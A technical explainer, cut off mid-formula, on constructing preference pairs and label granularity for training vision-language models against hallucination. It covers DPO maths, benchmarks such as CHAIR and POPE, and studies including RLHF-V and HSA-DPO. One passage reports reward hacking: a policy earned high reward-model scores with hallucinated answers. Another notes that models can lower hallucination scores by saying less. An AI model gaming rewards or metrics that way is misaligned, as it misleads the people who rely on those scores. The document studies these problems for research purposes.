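# How preference data for vision-language models is built: negative examples and the granularity of labels

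## Preference pairs for models that read images

A vision-language model takes an image and text, usually a question or an instruction, and answers in text. Developers typically build one by connecting an image encoder to a large language model, training the two together on captioned images, and then fine-tuning the result on instructions paired with good answers. The model can then describe a photograph or work out a sum from a diagram, but it sometimes makes statements that the image does not support, which researchers call *hallucinations*. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reports that people found obvious hallucinations in 45.9% of the answers they checked from GPT-4V, then the most advanced model of its kind.

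Preference training is a common remedy. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same image and question, mark one answer in each pair as better, and adjust the model to make the better answer more probable and the worse one less probable. How to make the pairs is less settled. The worse answer can contain a mistake that a model made on its own or one that someone deliberately added to a correct answer, and the model being trained may not learn the same thing from both. Developers also have to decide whether each label applies to the whole answer or only to the wrong word or reasoning step.

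### The parts of a pair

Suppose a photograph shows a brown dog asleep on a sofa, with a book beside it. The prompt is "Describe this image", and there are two captions:

- Chosen: "A brown dog is asleep on a sofa. A book lies next to it."
- Rejected: "A brown dog is asleep on a sofa. A remote lies next to it."

A *preference pair* consists of an image, a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The rejected answer is called the *negative example*, or negative for short. In a few datasets, the negative is instead an altered image, which is paired with the correct photograph under the same caption. A pair of captions records only which one is better, so if the rejected caption mentions a remote control that isn't in the photograph, the label doesn't identify the word "remote" as the error.

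*Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (Amirloo, Fauconnier et al., Apple, 2024) sorts published datasets by where the preference comes from and finds two methods, ranking and construction.

Ranking means sampling several answers from one or more models and having a person or a stronger model pick the better one. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) sampled answers from the model they were about to train. They asked crowdworkers which of two answers had fewer hallucinations and, in case of a tie, which was more helpful. The errors in such pairs are natural, since a model made them unaided, but two sampled answers differ in many ways at once. Suppose the second sample for the dog photograph had been "The image shows a black dog resting on a couch beside an open book." This caption gets the book right but the colour wrong,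 and the "remote" caption does the reverse. Yu and colleagues report that annotators often cannot agree on which answer is better in cases like this, and that even a clear ranking leaves the correct answer unknown, because both candidates may be flawed. The two captions also differ in phrasing and length, and a model can learn from those differences even though they have nothing to do with accuracy.

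Construction means editing one answer to get the other, either by correcting mistakes or by adding them. Yu and colleagues had people correct the wrong parts of a model's answer, then used the corrected text as the chosen answer and the model's original text as the rejected one. The POVID dataset was built the other way, by prompting GPT-4V to put mistakes into correct answers. Such a mistake is an *injected error*, and the answer that contains it is a perturbation-based negative.

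Reading the dog pair doesn't reveal whether "remote" came from the model being trained or from an editor. If the model wrote it, training on the pair lowers the probability of something the model actually says, whereas an editor's "remote" may be something the model was never inclined to say. Researchers call answers *on-policy* when they come from the model being trained, or are at least likely under it, and *off-policy* otherwise. ("Policy" is a reinforcement learning term for the model seen as a probability distribution over answers.) Amirloo and colleagues point out that most preference datasets are off-policy, and that even answers sampled from the model being trained become less on-policy as training changes it.

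### From a preference to a loss

To train on a pair, one needs a number that gets smaller as the model gets better at telling the two answers apart. The usual starting point is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns scores into probabilities of winning. Write $x$ for the input (image and prompt together), $y_w$ for the chosen or winning answer and $y_l$ for the rejected or losing one. Assume that every answer has a score $r(x,y)$, its reward. Then the probability that a judge prefers $y_w$ is

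$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. A lead of one point gives about 0.73.

In the older way of using this model, developers first fit a separate reward model to the preferences, then use reinforcement learning to train the policy to produce high-reward answers. Training also penalizes the policy for drifting from the *reference policy*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is a frozen copy of the starting model. The penalty is a constant $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another.

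Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does the job in one stage. Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) retraces the derivation. The penalized problem has an exact solution. The best possible policy $\pi^*$ is the reference policy with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward:

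$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Here $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. (An answer with zero probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ keeps zero probability whatever its reward, which will matter for off-policy data.) Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi^*(y|x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)+\log Z(x)\big].$$

The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends only on the input, so it is the same for both answers and drops out when one subtracts their rewards. What remains goes into the Bradley-Terry formula, with the policy under training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ ($\theta$ stands for its adjustable weights). The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the chosen answer wins:

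$$L=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\Delta(y_w|x)-\beta\,\Delta(y_l|x)\Big),\qquad \Delta(y|x)=\log\pi_\theta(y|x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x).$$

Here $\Delta(y|x)$ is the change in an answer's log-probability since training began, which is also the logarithm of the ratio between its new and old probabilities. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of the "book" caption by 2 and lowered that of the "remote" caption by 3, with $\beta=0.1$. The quantity in the large brackets, the margin, is $0.1\times(2-(-3))=0.5$. Then $\sigma(0.5)\approx0.622$, and the loss is about 0.474. Before the first training step, both changes are zero and the loss is $\log 2\approx0.693$. The loss can fall much less in real runs. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) describes DPO training of a small vision-language model, also with $\beta=0.1$, in which the loss started at 0.69 and ended between 0.64 and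 0.68.

The loss depends only on the difference between the change in the correct caption's log-probability and the change in the rejected caption's. If the first rises by 2 and the second falls by 3, the loss is the same as if they fall by 1 and 6 respectively. The loss can therefore improve while the correct caption becomes less probable.

The formula also has a consequence for the correct words in a rejected answer. A model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), so the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens:

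$$\log\pi(y|x)=\sum_i \log p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i}),$$

where $y_i$ is the $i$-th token and $y_{<i}$ is everything before it. This sum over the whole answer is what enters the loss. Differentiate the loss, and every token of the chosen answer gets an upward push of size $\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})$, while every token of the rejected answer gets a downward push of the same size. In the worked example that is about 0.038 per token. The push on "remote" is no stronger than the push on "lies".

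How much harm this does depends on how similar the two answers are. The dog captions share their first nine words, and because each of these words follows the same text in both captions, the upward and downward pushes cancel exactly. At the tenth word, training makes the intended correction by pushing "book" up and "remote" down. The last four words, "lies next to it", don't cancel because they follow different words. Training pushes them up after "book" and down after "remote", though they are fine in both places. If the "black dog" caption is the rejected one instead, it differs from the chosen caption from the first word on, so nothing cancels, and training pushes down a dozen good words because of one wrong adjective. A pair constructed with a small edit therefore localizes the error to some extent even under plain DPO, without labels on individual words.

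The misplaced pushes on individual words might average out over many pairs, since good words appear in both preferred and rejected answers and bad ones mostly in rejected answers. Some evidence suggests that this works only partly. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) plots the reward that a DPO-trained text model implicitly gives each token in a pair of answers. The rewards were nearly uniform, although several wrong tokens got lower values. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a single text-only pair in a paper that proposes a competing method.

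### How much text one verdict covers

*Label granularity* is the size of the unit that receives a verdict. For the rejected dog caption the levels look like this:

| Unit | Verdicts on the "remote" caption |
|---|---|
| Whole answer | Worse than the other caption, or simply "contains a hallucination" |
| Sentence | First sentence right, second wrong |
| Claim | Right: there is a dog, it is brown, it is asleep, it is on a sofa. Wrong: there is a remote, the remote is next to the dog |
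| Span | "remote" wrong, the rest right |
| Token | A separate verdict or weight for each of the 14 words, or for the pieces the model splits them into |

One wrong word makes two claims false here, so counts of errors at different levels don't have to agree.

Coarse labels can be derived mechanically from fine ones, but not the reverse. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unified Hallucination Detection for Multimodal Large Language Models*, labelled individual claims by hand, then counted a segment as hallucinated if any claim in it was, and a whole response as hallucinated if any segment was. Under this rule, a long description with one error gets the same label as a description that is wrong throughout. A preference between two answers is a little more informative, because it can at least rank the mostly correct description higher, but it is still a single judgment on a lot of text.

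Reasoning problems add another unit to label, the step, and another kind of coarse label. Suppose a drawing shows three boxes with four apples in each, and the question is how many apples there are. One model answers: "There are four boxes. Each box holds three apples. 4 × 3 = 12." Another answers: "There are three boxes. Each box holds four apples. 3 × 4 = 14."

| Answer | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Final result |
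|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Four boxes… 12" | Wrong | Wrong | Sound arithmetic on wrong numbers | Correct |
| "Three boxes… 14" | Right | Right | Wrong | Incorrect |

Judgments of the separate steps are *process labels*. Annotators need a convention for a step like 4 × 3 = 12, where the arithmetic is correct but based on a misreading of the picture. A judgment of the final result alone is an *outcome label*. Under outcome labels, the "12" answer ranks higher even though it misdescribes the picture twice.

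Outcome labels and *response-level labels* both give one verdict per answer, but a response-level label covers everything in the answer and an outcome label covers only the final result. Somebody who checks the "12" answer against the drawing would mark it as hallucinated, whereas a program that compares 12 with the answer key would pass it. Captions have no final result to check, so the distinction doesn't arise for them. It matters a great deal for reasoning data, because outcome labels cost almost nothing and step labels are expensive. An outcome reward model gives one score per answer and a process reward model gives one per step. However, *ASTERISM* (2026) notes that developers can train a process reward model from human step labels or from outcome labels alone.

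### The hallucination tests

Five tests come up again and again in experiments on preference data.

- CHAIR, from Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, looks for mentions of 80 kinds of object in a caption and reports both the share of mentioned objects that are absent from the image and the share of captions with at least one absent object.
- Object HalBench, in the version of Yu and colleagues, applies the same two measures to detailed descriptions, which it elicits with eight different prompts.
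- POPE, from Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, consists of yes/no questions about whether an object is in the image, half of them about absent objects that the makers drew at random, from the most common objects, or from those that usually accompany what the image does show.
- AMBER, from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, combines free descriptions of 1,004 images with yes/no questions about the existence of objects, their attributes and whether they touch.
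- MMHal-Bench, from Sun and colleagues, has 96 open questions of eight types, with GPT-4 as a judge that reads a reference answer and a list of objects without seeing the image.

On the dog photograph, CHAIR finds three objects in the rejected caption (dog, sofa, remote). The remote is absent from the image, so the rate is one third. The "black dog" caption gets a perfect score because CHAIR checks objects and ignores colours. "Is there a remote in the image?" would make a good adversarial POPE question because remotes and sofas often appear together. Both of these older tests are still used. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) uses CHAIR on descriptions of up to 512 tokens, and *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) uses POPE with all three ways of choosing absent objects.

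A model can lower some of these scores by saying less. For a photo of a sleeping dog, the caption "A dog is asleep" has a CHAIR rate of zero. When Li and colleagues replaced the prompt "Generate a short caption of the image" with "Provide a brief description of the given image", mPLUG-Owl's captions became nearly three times as long, and the share with a hallucinated object rose from 25.4% to 76.8%. InstructBLIP had the lowest rates in their comparison and wrote the shortest captions. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (2025) found that hallucination gets worse as a description goes on. Sun and colleagues admit that short or evasive answers can do well on MMHal-Bench.

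The remedy is to report both how much a model gets wrong and how much it mentions. AMBER does this with a coverage score, the share of annotated objects that a model mentions, which can change how models compare. In the results of Wang and colleagues, 23.6% of Qwen-VL's descriptions contained a hallucination, against 30.7% of GPT-4V's, but Qwen-VL mentioned only 49.4% of the annotated objects, against 67.1% for GPT-4V. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) reports CHAIR together with recall, the share of real objects that a caption mentions, for the same reason. Many papers report CHAIR without recall, which makes a drop in CHAIR hard to interpret.

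The tests are also noisy. Most of Amirloo and colleagues' experiments levelled off between 86% and 88% on POPE. They checked 100 of the failures by hand and found that the official answer was wrong or disputable in about 20. They also disagreed with roughly a fifth of the MMHal-Bench scores they checked, often because the text-only judge model had marked down a correct detail missing from its reference. Sun and colleagues had reported 94% agreement between that judge and humans, but on answers from only two models. Yu and colleagues counted the hallucinations on MMHal-Bench by hand because they distrusted the judge.

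## Labels on whole answers and on parts of answers: LLaVA-RLHF, RLHF-V and HSA-DPO

In September 2023, Sun and colleagues released LLaVA-RLHF, the first vision-language model trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences. They further fine-tuned LLaVA, an open model, on questions and captions written by people. Then they took 10,000 conversations about images, held out from training, and sampled new versions of the last answer in each. Crowdworkers compared two versions at a time, at a total cost of $3,000, or 30 cents a comparison.

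Annotators first compared two answers for hallucinations, and compared their helpfulness only if they tied. The written instructions limited this second comparison to answers without errors, but the question on the form was which answer was "more helpful or less incorrect", so annotators could also apply it to two equally wrong answers. Both kinds of judgment were used to train a single reward model. A label could therefore mean that the rejected answer mentioned a handbag that was not in the image, or only that the chosen answer was more engaging.

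The reward model takes the image, the prompt and the whole answer as input, and converts its internal state at the last token into a single score. If a 60-word description mentions a handbag that isn't in the image, the score should be lower, but it applies to all 60 words. Reinforcement learning has to try many other answers to isolate the words that lowered the score.

In Sun and colleagues' first experiments, the reward model sometimes missed hallucinations, so the policy could earn high scores with answers that people would reject, a failure known as reward hacking. To reduce this, they gave the reward model extra facts to check answers against, such as five human-written captions of the image. They also penalized wrong answers to multiple-choice and yes/no questions, and they penalized length because the trained models wrote longer answers, which contained more hallucinations.

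LLaVA-RLHF was more helpful than the original LLaVA but only somewhat more accurate. On LLaVA-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers relative to its own, the smaller version's score rose from 86.3 to 94.1. Most of the gain came from complex questions (95.0 to 109.5), which often invite discussion beyond what the picture shows. Scores for detailed descriptions rose much less (74.6 to 79.0). People who checked the larger version's answers for Yu and colleagues found at least one error in 72.6% of them, compared with 80.8% for the original LLaVA.

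Yu and colleagues have a simple way to describe what is wrong with a single verdict. They split the difference $Y$ between a preferred and a rejected answer into three parts:

$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n.$$

$Y_p$ is what the judge cared about. $Y_s$ is a shallow pattern that happens to go with the preferred answers, such as a favourite opening phrase, and $Y_n$ is random variation in wording. For example, the correct dog caption might be paired with the rejected caption "The image shows a black dog resting on a couch beside an open book." The colour belongs to $Y_p$. "Couch" for "sofa" is $Y_n$, and so is "The image shows", unless rejected answers tend to begin that way, in which case it is $Y_s$. A model that learns $Y_s$ moves towards reward hacking, while $Y_n$ only slows learning. The pair gets the same label whichever part caused the preference.

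### Marking the wrong words, then correcting them

Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2023) labelled parts of answers in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, a month before LLaVA-RLHF came out. They used the model InstructBLIP to generate four detailed descriptions of each of 4,000 photographs. Ten annotators then marked stretches of text as accurate, inaccurate or "analysis", meaning subjective interpretation of the scene.

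This data contains no pairs, so Gunjal and colleagues changed the DPO loss to work on one marked segment at a time. For a segment $s$ that follows the input and earlier text $c$, the loss is

$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\pm\,\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s|c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s|c)}\right),$$

with a plus sign for accurate segments and a minus sign for inaccurate ones. Training on "A remote lies next to it" can now push down "remote" and leave the other words alone. But nothing in the label supplies the word "book". The probability that "remote" loses may go to "phone" instead.

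In a human check on 50 images, the accurate share of the descriptive text rose from 71% to 83%. When Gunjal and colleagues also treated analysis as an error, the share was only 70%, and it fell to 58% when they sampled answers with more randomness. They suspect this happened because InstructBLIP often ends a description with a sentence of analysis. If training makes that sentence less likely, the description goes on longer, and the model runs out of accurate things to add.

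RLHF-V, which Yu and colleagues published in December 2023, adds the missing correct wording. Its annotators read answers from a model called Muffin to about 1,400 prompts and rewrote only the wrong segments. The answers averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments. Because annotators left the rest of the text alone, most of $Y_s$ and $Y_n$ disappears from the pair of original and corrected answers.

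The corrections also amount to a survey of natural errors:

| Type of error | Share of corrections |
|---|---|
| Objects | 41.2% |
| Positions | 20.3% |
| Numbers | 16.5% |
| Attributes | 10.0% |
| Actions | 5.3% |
| Other | 6.8% |

This mix of errors comes from one model in 2023, but it is a useful comparison for errors that people write deliberately. To match it, an editor would have to put one object in the wrong position for every two that they invent or misidentify. CHAIR and Object HalBench check only objects, so they leave out nearly three in five of these errors.

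Natural errors also depend on the scene. Models tend to mention people in street scenes, for example, even when the photograph shows none. Yu and colleagues measured how often models invent common objects, first across all images and then in the kind of scene where each object usually appears. Averaged over four kinds of scene, LLaVA-1.5's rate rose from 21.8% to 31.0%, and RLHF-V's from 3.9% to 5.6%. They take RLHF-V's smaller rise, 1.7 points compared with 9.2, as a sign that corrections teach a model not to over-generalize. In relative terms, however, both rates rose by a little over 40%, so although RLHF-V invents far fewer objects, its errors still depend on the scene.

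### What the extra weight does

Yu and colleagues replace plain DPO's sum of token log-probabilities with a weighted average in which corrected tokens count for more:

$$\log\pi(y|x)=\frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{y_i\in y_u}\log p(y_i|x,y_{<i})+\gamma\sum_{y_i\in y_c}\log p(y_i|x,y_{<i})\right],\qquad N=|y_u|+\gamma|y_c|.$$

Here $y_u$ is the set of unchanged tokens, $y_c$ the set of corrected ones, and $\gamma$ the extra weight, which they set to 5. Dividing by $N$ keeps long answers from getting larger scores just for being long. The rest of the DPO loss stays the same.

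Suppose an annotator has corrected "remote" to "book" in the dog caption, and each word is one token. Thirteen words are unchanged and one is corrected, so $N=13+5=18$, and "remote" accounts for 5/18 of the score, or 28%. In an unweighted average, it would account for 7%.

That sounds like a big change, but the nine words before the correction cancel between the two captions anyway. What remains is the corrected word and the four words after it. Plain DPO pushes on them in the ratio one to four, and the weighted loss in the ratio five to four. (If the correction makes the answer longer or shorter, $N$ differs between the two sides and the shared words no longer cancel exactly.)

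Yu and colleagues tested the loss with and without the weights. People checked 146 answers for errors of any kind, and separately judged the answers to MMHal-Bench's 96 questions, which are also among the 146. All figures are percentages of answers with an error:

| Model | Any error | Objects | Positions | Numbers | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 74.7 | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 | 68.8 |
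| After fine-tuning on VQAv2 only | 65.1 | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 58.3 |
| Then plain DPO on corrected pairs | 57.5 | 21.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 54.2 |
| Then weighted DPO instead (RLHF-V) | 55.5 | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 | 52.1 |

The last two rows use the same pairs, annotators and corrected answers, and differ only in the weights. The overall gap of two points is three answers out of 146. The weighted version did better on positions, worse on numbers and the same on objects. The corrections clearly helped, especially with objects, but there is little sign that training also needed the weights to mark where they were. A pair with small edits already contains most of the information about where the edits are.

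The table also shows that half of the fall from 74.7% to 55.5% came before any preference training, from fine-tuning on VQAv2, a set of short questions about images with human answers. On Object HalBench, the share of descriptions with an invented object fell from 50.5% to 12.2%, and this headline result probably has a similar explanation. Fu, Huangfu and colleagues (2025), in *CHiP*, later measured 21.5% for Muffin with only the VQAv2 fine-tuning. If the two measurements are comparable, three quarters of the fall did not come from the corrections.

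Yu and colleagues also compared their data with whole-answer rankings. They trained on 2,200 of the LLaVA-RLHF comparisons and found that 200 of their own corrected pairs did about as well. This is an impressive ratio, but it isn't a measurement of granularity. The annotators and the prompts were different. The LLaVA-RLHF answers came from another model, so they were off-policy for Muffin. And the chosen answer in a ranked pair may itself contain errors, whereas a person had repaired every chosen answer in RLHF-V. Any of these could account for a good part of the gap. (Amirloo and colleagues later retrained a different model on RLHF-V's pairs, alongside other datasets.)

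### A detector in place of annotators

Human correction is slow, so the next step was to automate it. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a four-step pipeline called HSA-DPO, short for hallucination severity-aware DPO.

1. The model to be improved answers requests for detailed descriptions and complex questions about images. GPT-4 or GPT-4V goes through a small set of these answers sentence by sentence. For each hallucination it records the type (object, attribute or relationship), a reason, and a severity of 1, 2 or 3. For descriptions, GPT-4 also gets a human-made list of the objects in the image and their locations.
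2. An open model learns from these labels to do the same job, and becomes the detector.
3. The detector marks the errors in a larger set of answers, and LLaVA-1.5 rewrites each answer to remove them. The rewritten answer is the chosen one and the original is the rejected one, so the negatives still contain natural errors.
4. The model trains on the pairs with a loss that takes severity into account.

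The last step throws away most of the detail. Xiao and colleagues average the severity scores over all the sentences of the rejected answer, with zero for a correct sentence, and multiply by the result $S$:

$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-S\,\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right).$$

The loss receives one number per answer and no information about which sentence was wrong. If the detector rates the second sentence of the "remote" caption as a major error, then $S=(0+3)/2=1.5$. The downward push on the rejected caption is now one and a half times the upward push on the chosen one, so the pushes on the shared words "A brown dog is asleep on a sofa" no longer cancel, and these words get a net push down even though they are correct. In a ten-sentence description whose only error is a major one, $S$ is 0.3, and training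 penalizes the rejected answer less than plain DPO would. The term $Z(x)$ also doesn't cancel unless $S=1$, so this loss doesn't follow from the derivation of DPO.

Whatever the merits of the loss, the trained model made far fewer errors. Xiao and colleagues also took the pipeline apart to see which pieces mattered:

| Training of LLaVA-1.5 | Object HalBench: descriptions with an invented object | AMBER: descriptions with a hallucination | AMBER: coverage of real objects |
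|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3% | 36.4% | 51.0% |
| Rewriting without the detector's marks | 42.1% | 32.4% | 52.1% |
| Coarse feedback from GPT-4V | 17.0% | 27.3% | 53.6% |
| Detector's marks, plain DPO | 6.7% | 15.5% | 47.8% |
| Detector's marks, severity-weighted DPO | 5.3% | 13.4% | 47.3% |

The first column of results is the score usually called sentence-level CHAIR, although it counts whole descriptions rather than sentences. In relative terms, the full method cut this score by 68.8% and the AMBER hallucination rate by 50.9% compared with coarse feedback. These are the paper's figures for the value of fine-grained labels.

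The effect of granularity is hard to isolate in HSA-DPO's comparison of coarse and fine-grained feedback, because the labeller changed too. The paper describes the coarse condition only as "coarse-grained GPT-4V feedback", while the fine-grained labels came from a detector trained for the job. The two labellers may differ greatly in accuracy. On a test set that Xiao and colleagues labelled by hand, the detector was right about 87.3% of segments and GPT-4V about 63.3%, mainly because GPT-4V flagged so many correct ones. The chosen answers probably changed as well, and the paper doesn't report how many pairs the coarse condition used.

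The model trained with coarse feedback mentioned 53.6% of the objects in the images, while the one trained with the full method mentioned 47.3%, so the latter made fewer errors partly because it described less. That probably doesn't explain the whole reduction, since the share of mentioned objects that were absent from the image also fell, from 5.0% to 2.1%.

The second row of the table shows more about what the marks do. When LLaVA-1.5 rewrote answers without being told where the errors were, training on the results achieved almost nothing, because a rewriter that can't find the mistakes leaves them in the chosen answers. With the marks, plain DPO gave a hallucination rate of 6.7% on Object HalBench. Adding the severity weights lowered it to 5.3%, a difference of about four descriptions if the test had its usual 300. Nearly all the benefit came from using the fine-grained labels to write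 better chosen answers, rather than to weight the loss.

The other attraction of a detector is price. Xiao and colleagues give these figures for 16,000 pairs:

| Source of feedback | Time to train models | Time per pair | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | None | Over 20 seconds | $4,800 |
| GPT-4V | None | 8 seconds | $1,600 |
| HSA-DPO pipeline | 5.7 hours | 5 seconds | $600 |

Human annotation works out at 30 cents a pair, GPT-4V at 10 cents and the pipeline at just under 4, all in 2024 prices. Sun and colleagues paid the same 30 cents for choosing between two answers, but finding and rewriting two or three errors in a 64-word answer is surely more work. The pipeline may therefore save more on corrections than the table shows.

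*Beyond Seeing* (Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad, November 2026) tested the severity weights again by training the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on the 8,386 pairs that the HSA-DPO team had released. Plain DPO lowered the Object HalBench rate from 53.0% to 37.67%, and severity-weighted DPO lowered it to 38.0%, a difference of one description out of 300. On AMBER, the hallucination rates were 25.2% and 25.1%, respectively. Each result comes from one training run, but these results don't suggest that the weights help.

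Training on the pairs still reduced hallucination, though much less than in the original paper, which used a larger model. Coverage fell from 51.7% to about 50%, and on POPE's adversarial questions the untrained model scored slightly higher than any of the trained ones. Alqahtani and colleagues also used two newer models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o mini, to check whether each chosen answer was a clear improvement. A pair needed approval from only one model, but 7% were still rejected, or 15% when the models were given two worked examples. These judgments also came from machines, but they suggest that the automatic rewriter often left errors.

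### Comparisons that hold more fixed

Differences in the labeller and the chosen answers can confound a comparison of granularity, and one way to avoid this is to train without preference pairs. In *FGAIF*, Jing and Du (2024) used reinforcement learning, where the policy generates its own answers and the labels are used only to train the reward. They split each answer into parts of sentences, used ChatGPT to list the facts in each part, and used LLaVA-1.5 to check every fact against the image. They then trained three reward models on these labels, one each for invented objects, wrong attributes and wrong relationships. During training, the policy receives a reward at the end of each part of a sentence instead of one at the end of the answer.

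For comparison, Jing and Du trained a single reward model that scores whole answers, also on labels from AI models. The policy trained with it put an invented object in 7.0% of captions, the same as without reinforcement learning, compared with 6.2% for the fine-grained version. The gap was much wider on MMHal-Bench, where 60% of its answers contained a hallucination, compared with 36% for the fine-grained version, but that test is small and its judge is unreliable.

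This comparison changed both the size of the labelled unit and whether error types were treated separately. Another of their experiments helps to separate the two effects. When they kept the rewards on parts of sentences but removed the reward model for invented objects, the results were 6.8% on captions and 56% on MMHal-Bench, nearly as bad as with the single coarse reward. So a good part of the fine-grained advantage may come from having a separate reward model for each kind of error, regardless of where in the answer the reward is given.

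Fu and colleagues instead kept the data fixed. Their method, CHiP, adds several losses to DPO, and in the main ablation they trained every version of LLaVA-1.6 on the same 5,000 pairs from a later release of RLHF-V. The segment loss gives extra weight to the words that differ between the two answers, much as RLHF-V does. It needs no new labels because the segments can be found by comparing the two texts. The "token-level" loss measures, token by token, how far the policy has moved from the reference policy on each answer, and doesn't use labels on individual tokens. A third loss trains the model on a noisy copy of the image.

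On Object HalBench, a model trained with plain DPO mentioned an invented object in 11.0% of its descriptions. Adding the segment and token losses lowered this to 9.2%, or five or six fewer descriptions out of 300. These two losses had a larger effect when combined with the image loss, lowering the rate from 9.8% to 4.9%.

The labeller, the number of pairs and the chosen answers are the same in this comparison, so any real difference must come from the losses. That difference could still be due to stronger training, because each added loss also increases the total training signal, and Fu and colleagues report no run of plain DPO with a stronger signal. Coverage on AMBER stayed at 61.0% under plain DPO and fell to 57.8% under the full method. Fu and colleagues also chose the weight of the segment loss by its results on AMBER, which somewhat inflates their AMBER scores.

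An ablation in *Systematic Reward Gap Optimization for Mitigating VLM Hallucinations* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing granularity alone. The researchers sampled several answers per image from LLaVA-1.5 and had a larger model rank them under two conditions. In the first, the larger model judged whole answers. In the second, LLaVA-1.5 split each answer into short statements, the larger model judged each statement, and those judgments determined the ranking, a kind of scoring that RLAIF-V had introduced. Each condition used 8,000 pairs and the same labeller, and neither was the method the paper proposes.

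| Training of LLaVA-1.5 | Object HalBench: descriptions with an invented object | AMBER: accuracy on yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 73.5% |
| Ranking of whole answers | 25.5% | 73.5% |
| Ranking after splitting into statements | 9.7% | 80.9% |

This large difference can't come from fine-grained training, because both conditions used plain DPO with one label per pair. The finer judging changed which answers won. It is easier to check whether there is a remote next to the dog than to grade a paragraph, so the larger model presumably picked the more accurate answer more often. He and colleagues don't report how many real objects each model mentioned, which is the main gap in the evidence.

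The same set of experiments includes a small test comparing LLaVA-1.5's own errors with errors written by an AI rewriter. When the rewriter improved the chosen answer and LLaVA-1.5's original answer was the rejected one, the hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 11.3%. When the rewriter also wrote the rejected answer, the rate was 15.6%.

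## Errors written into correct answers: POVID, VaPR and APASI

Despite He and colleagues' result, many datasets use errors written by an AI editor because they are convenient. If an editor changes "book" to "remote" in a correct caption, nobody has to judge which version is better. The wrong word is also known, and the editor can leave the rest alone, so most of the pushes on good words cancel. Written errors are also cheap. Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025) report in *VAPR* that generating their data with GPT-4o cost about $300, or about one cent for each of 30,000 pairs, compared with 30 cents for a human comparison in LLaVA-RLHF.

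All this assumes that the original answer is right and that the edit really makes it wrong. Neither is guaranteed.

### POVID: two kinds of negative

Zhou, Cui and colleagues built POVID in February 2024 (*Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*). They drew 17,000 examples at random from LLaVA's training data, including captions, short questions and reasoning problems. They used the existing answers as the chosen ones and had GPT-4V write the rejected ones.

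For captions, the prompt asked GPT-4V to keep the main meaning and suggested three kinds of mistake:

- an object that often appears in such scenes but is absent from this one
- a wrong number of objects, or a wrong relationship between them
- a wrong attribute, such as colour.

For reasoning problems, GPT-4V wrote out a reason and a result and put the mistake in the reason. It changed the result only if the mistake led to a different one. Some rejected answers therefore reach the right result through bad reasoning, and they would be labeled correct if only the result were checked.

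The edits could be extensive. One chosen caption describes two men in a small boat. GPT-4V added fishing poles and mentioned them three times to keep the caption consistent. It also changed a standing man to a sitting one and removed the headscarf that one of the men was wearing.

The other kind of negative comes from the model being trained. Zhou and colleagues add random noise $\epsilon$ to the image $v$:

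$$v^n=\sqrt{\bar{\xi}_k}\,v+\sqrt{1-\bar{\xi}_k}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\bar{\xi}_k$ shrinks as the number of noise steps $k$ grows. They used 500 steps, aiming for a picture that people could still recognize but that would make the model rely more on which words usually go together. In their example, the text so far mentions a knife, and the image also shows a plate. With some noise, "fork" becomes a likelier next word than "plate". With a lot of noise, the likeliest word is "pixel".

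The negative consists of the model's top guess at each position, given the noised input $x^n$ and the *correct* answer up to that point:

$$y^n_i=\arg\max_t\ \pi_\theta(t\mid x^n,\,y_{w,<i}).$$

After "A brown dog is asleep on a sofa. A", the model's top guess might be "remote". The next guess is based on the correct caption's "A book", not on "A remote", so it is probably "lies". The resulting caption shares most of its words with the correct one and changes as the model changes. However, some guesses differ from the correct caption without being wrong. If the model guesses "couch" where the caption has "sofa", training still makes "couch" less likely.

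The full loss combines the written negative $y^t$ with the noise-based one. With $\Delta(y|x)$ for the change in an answer's log-probability since training began, it is

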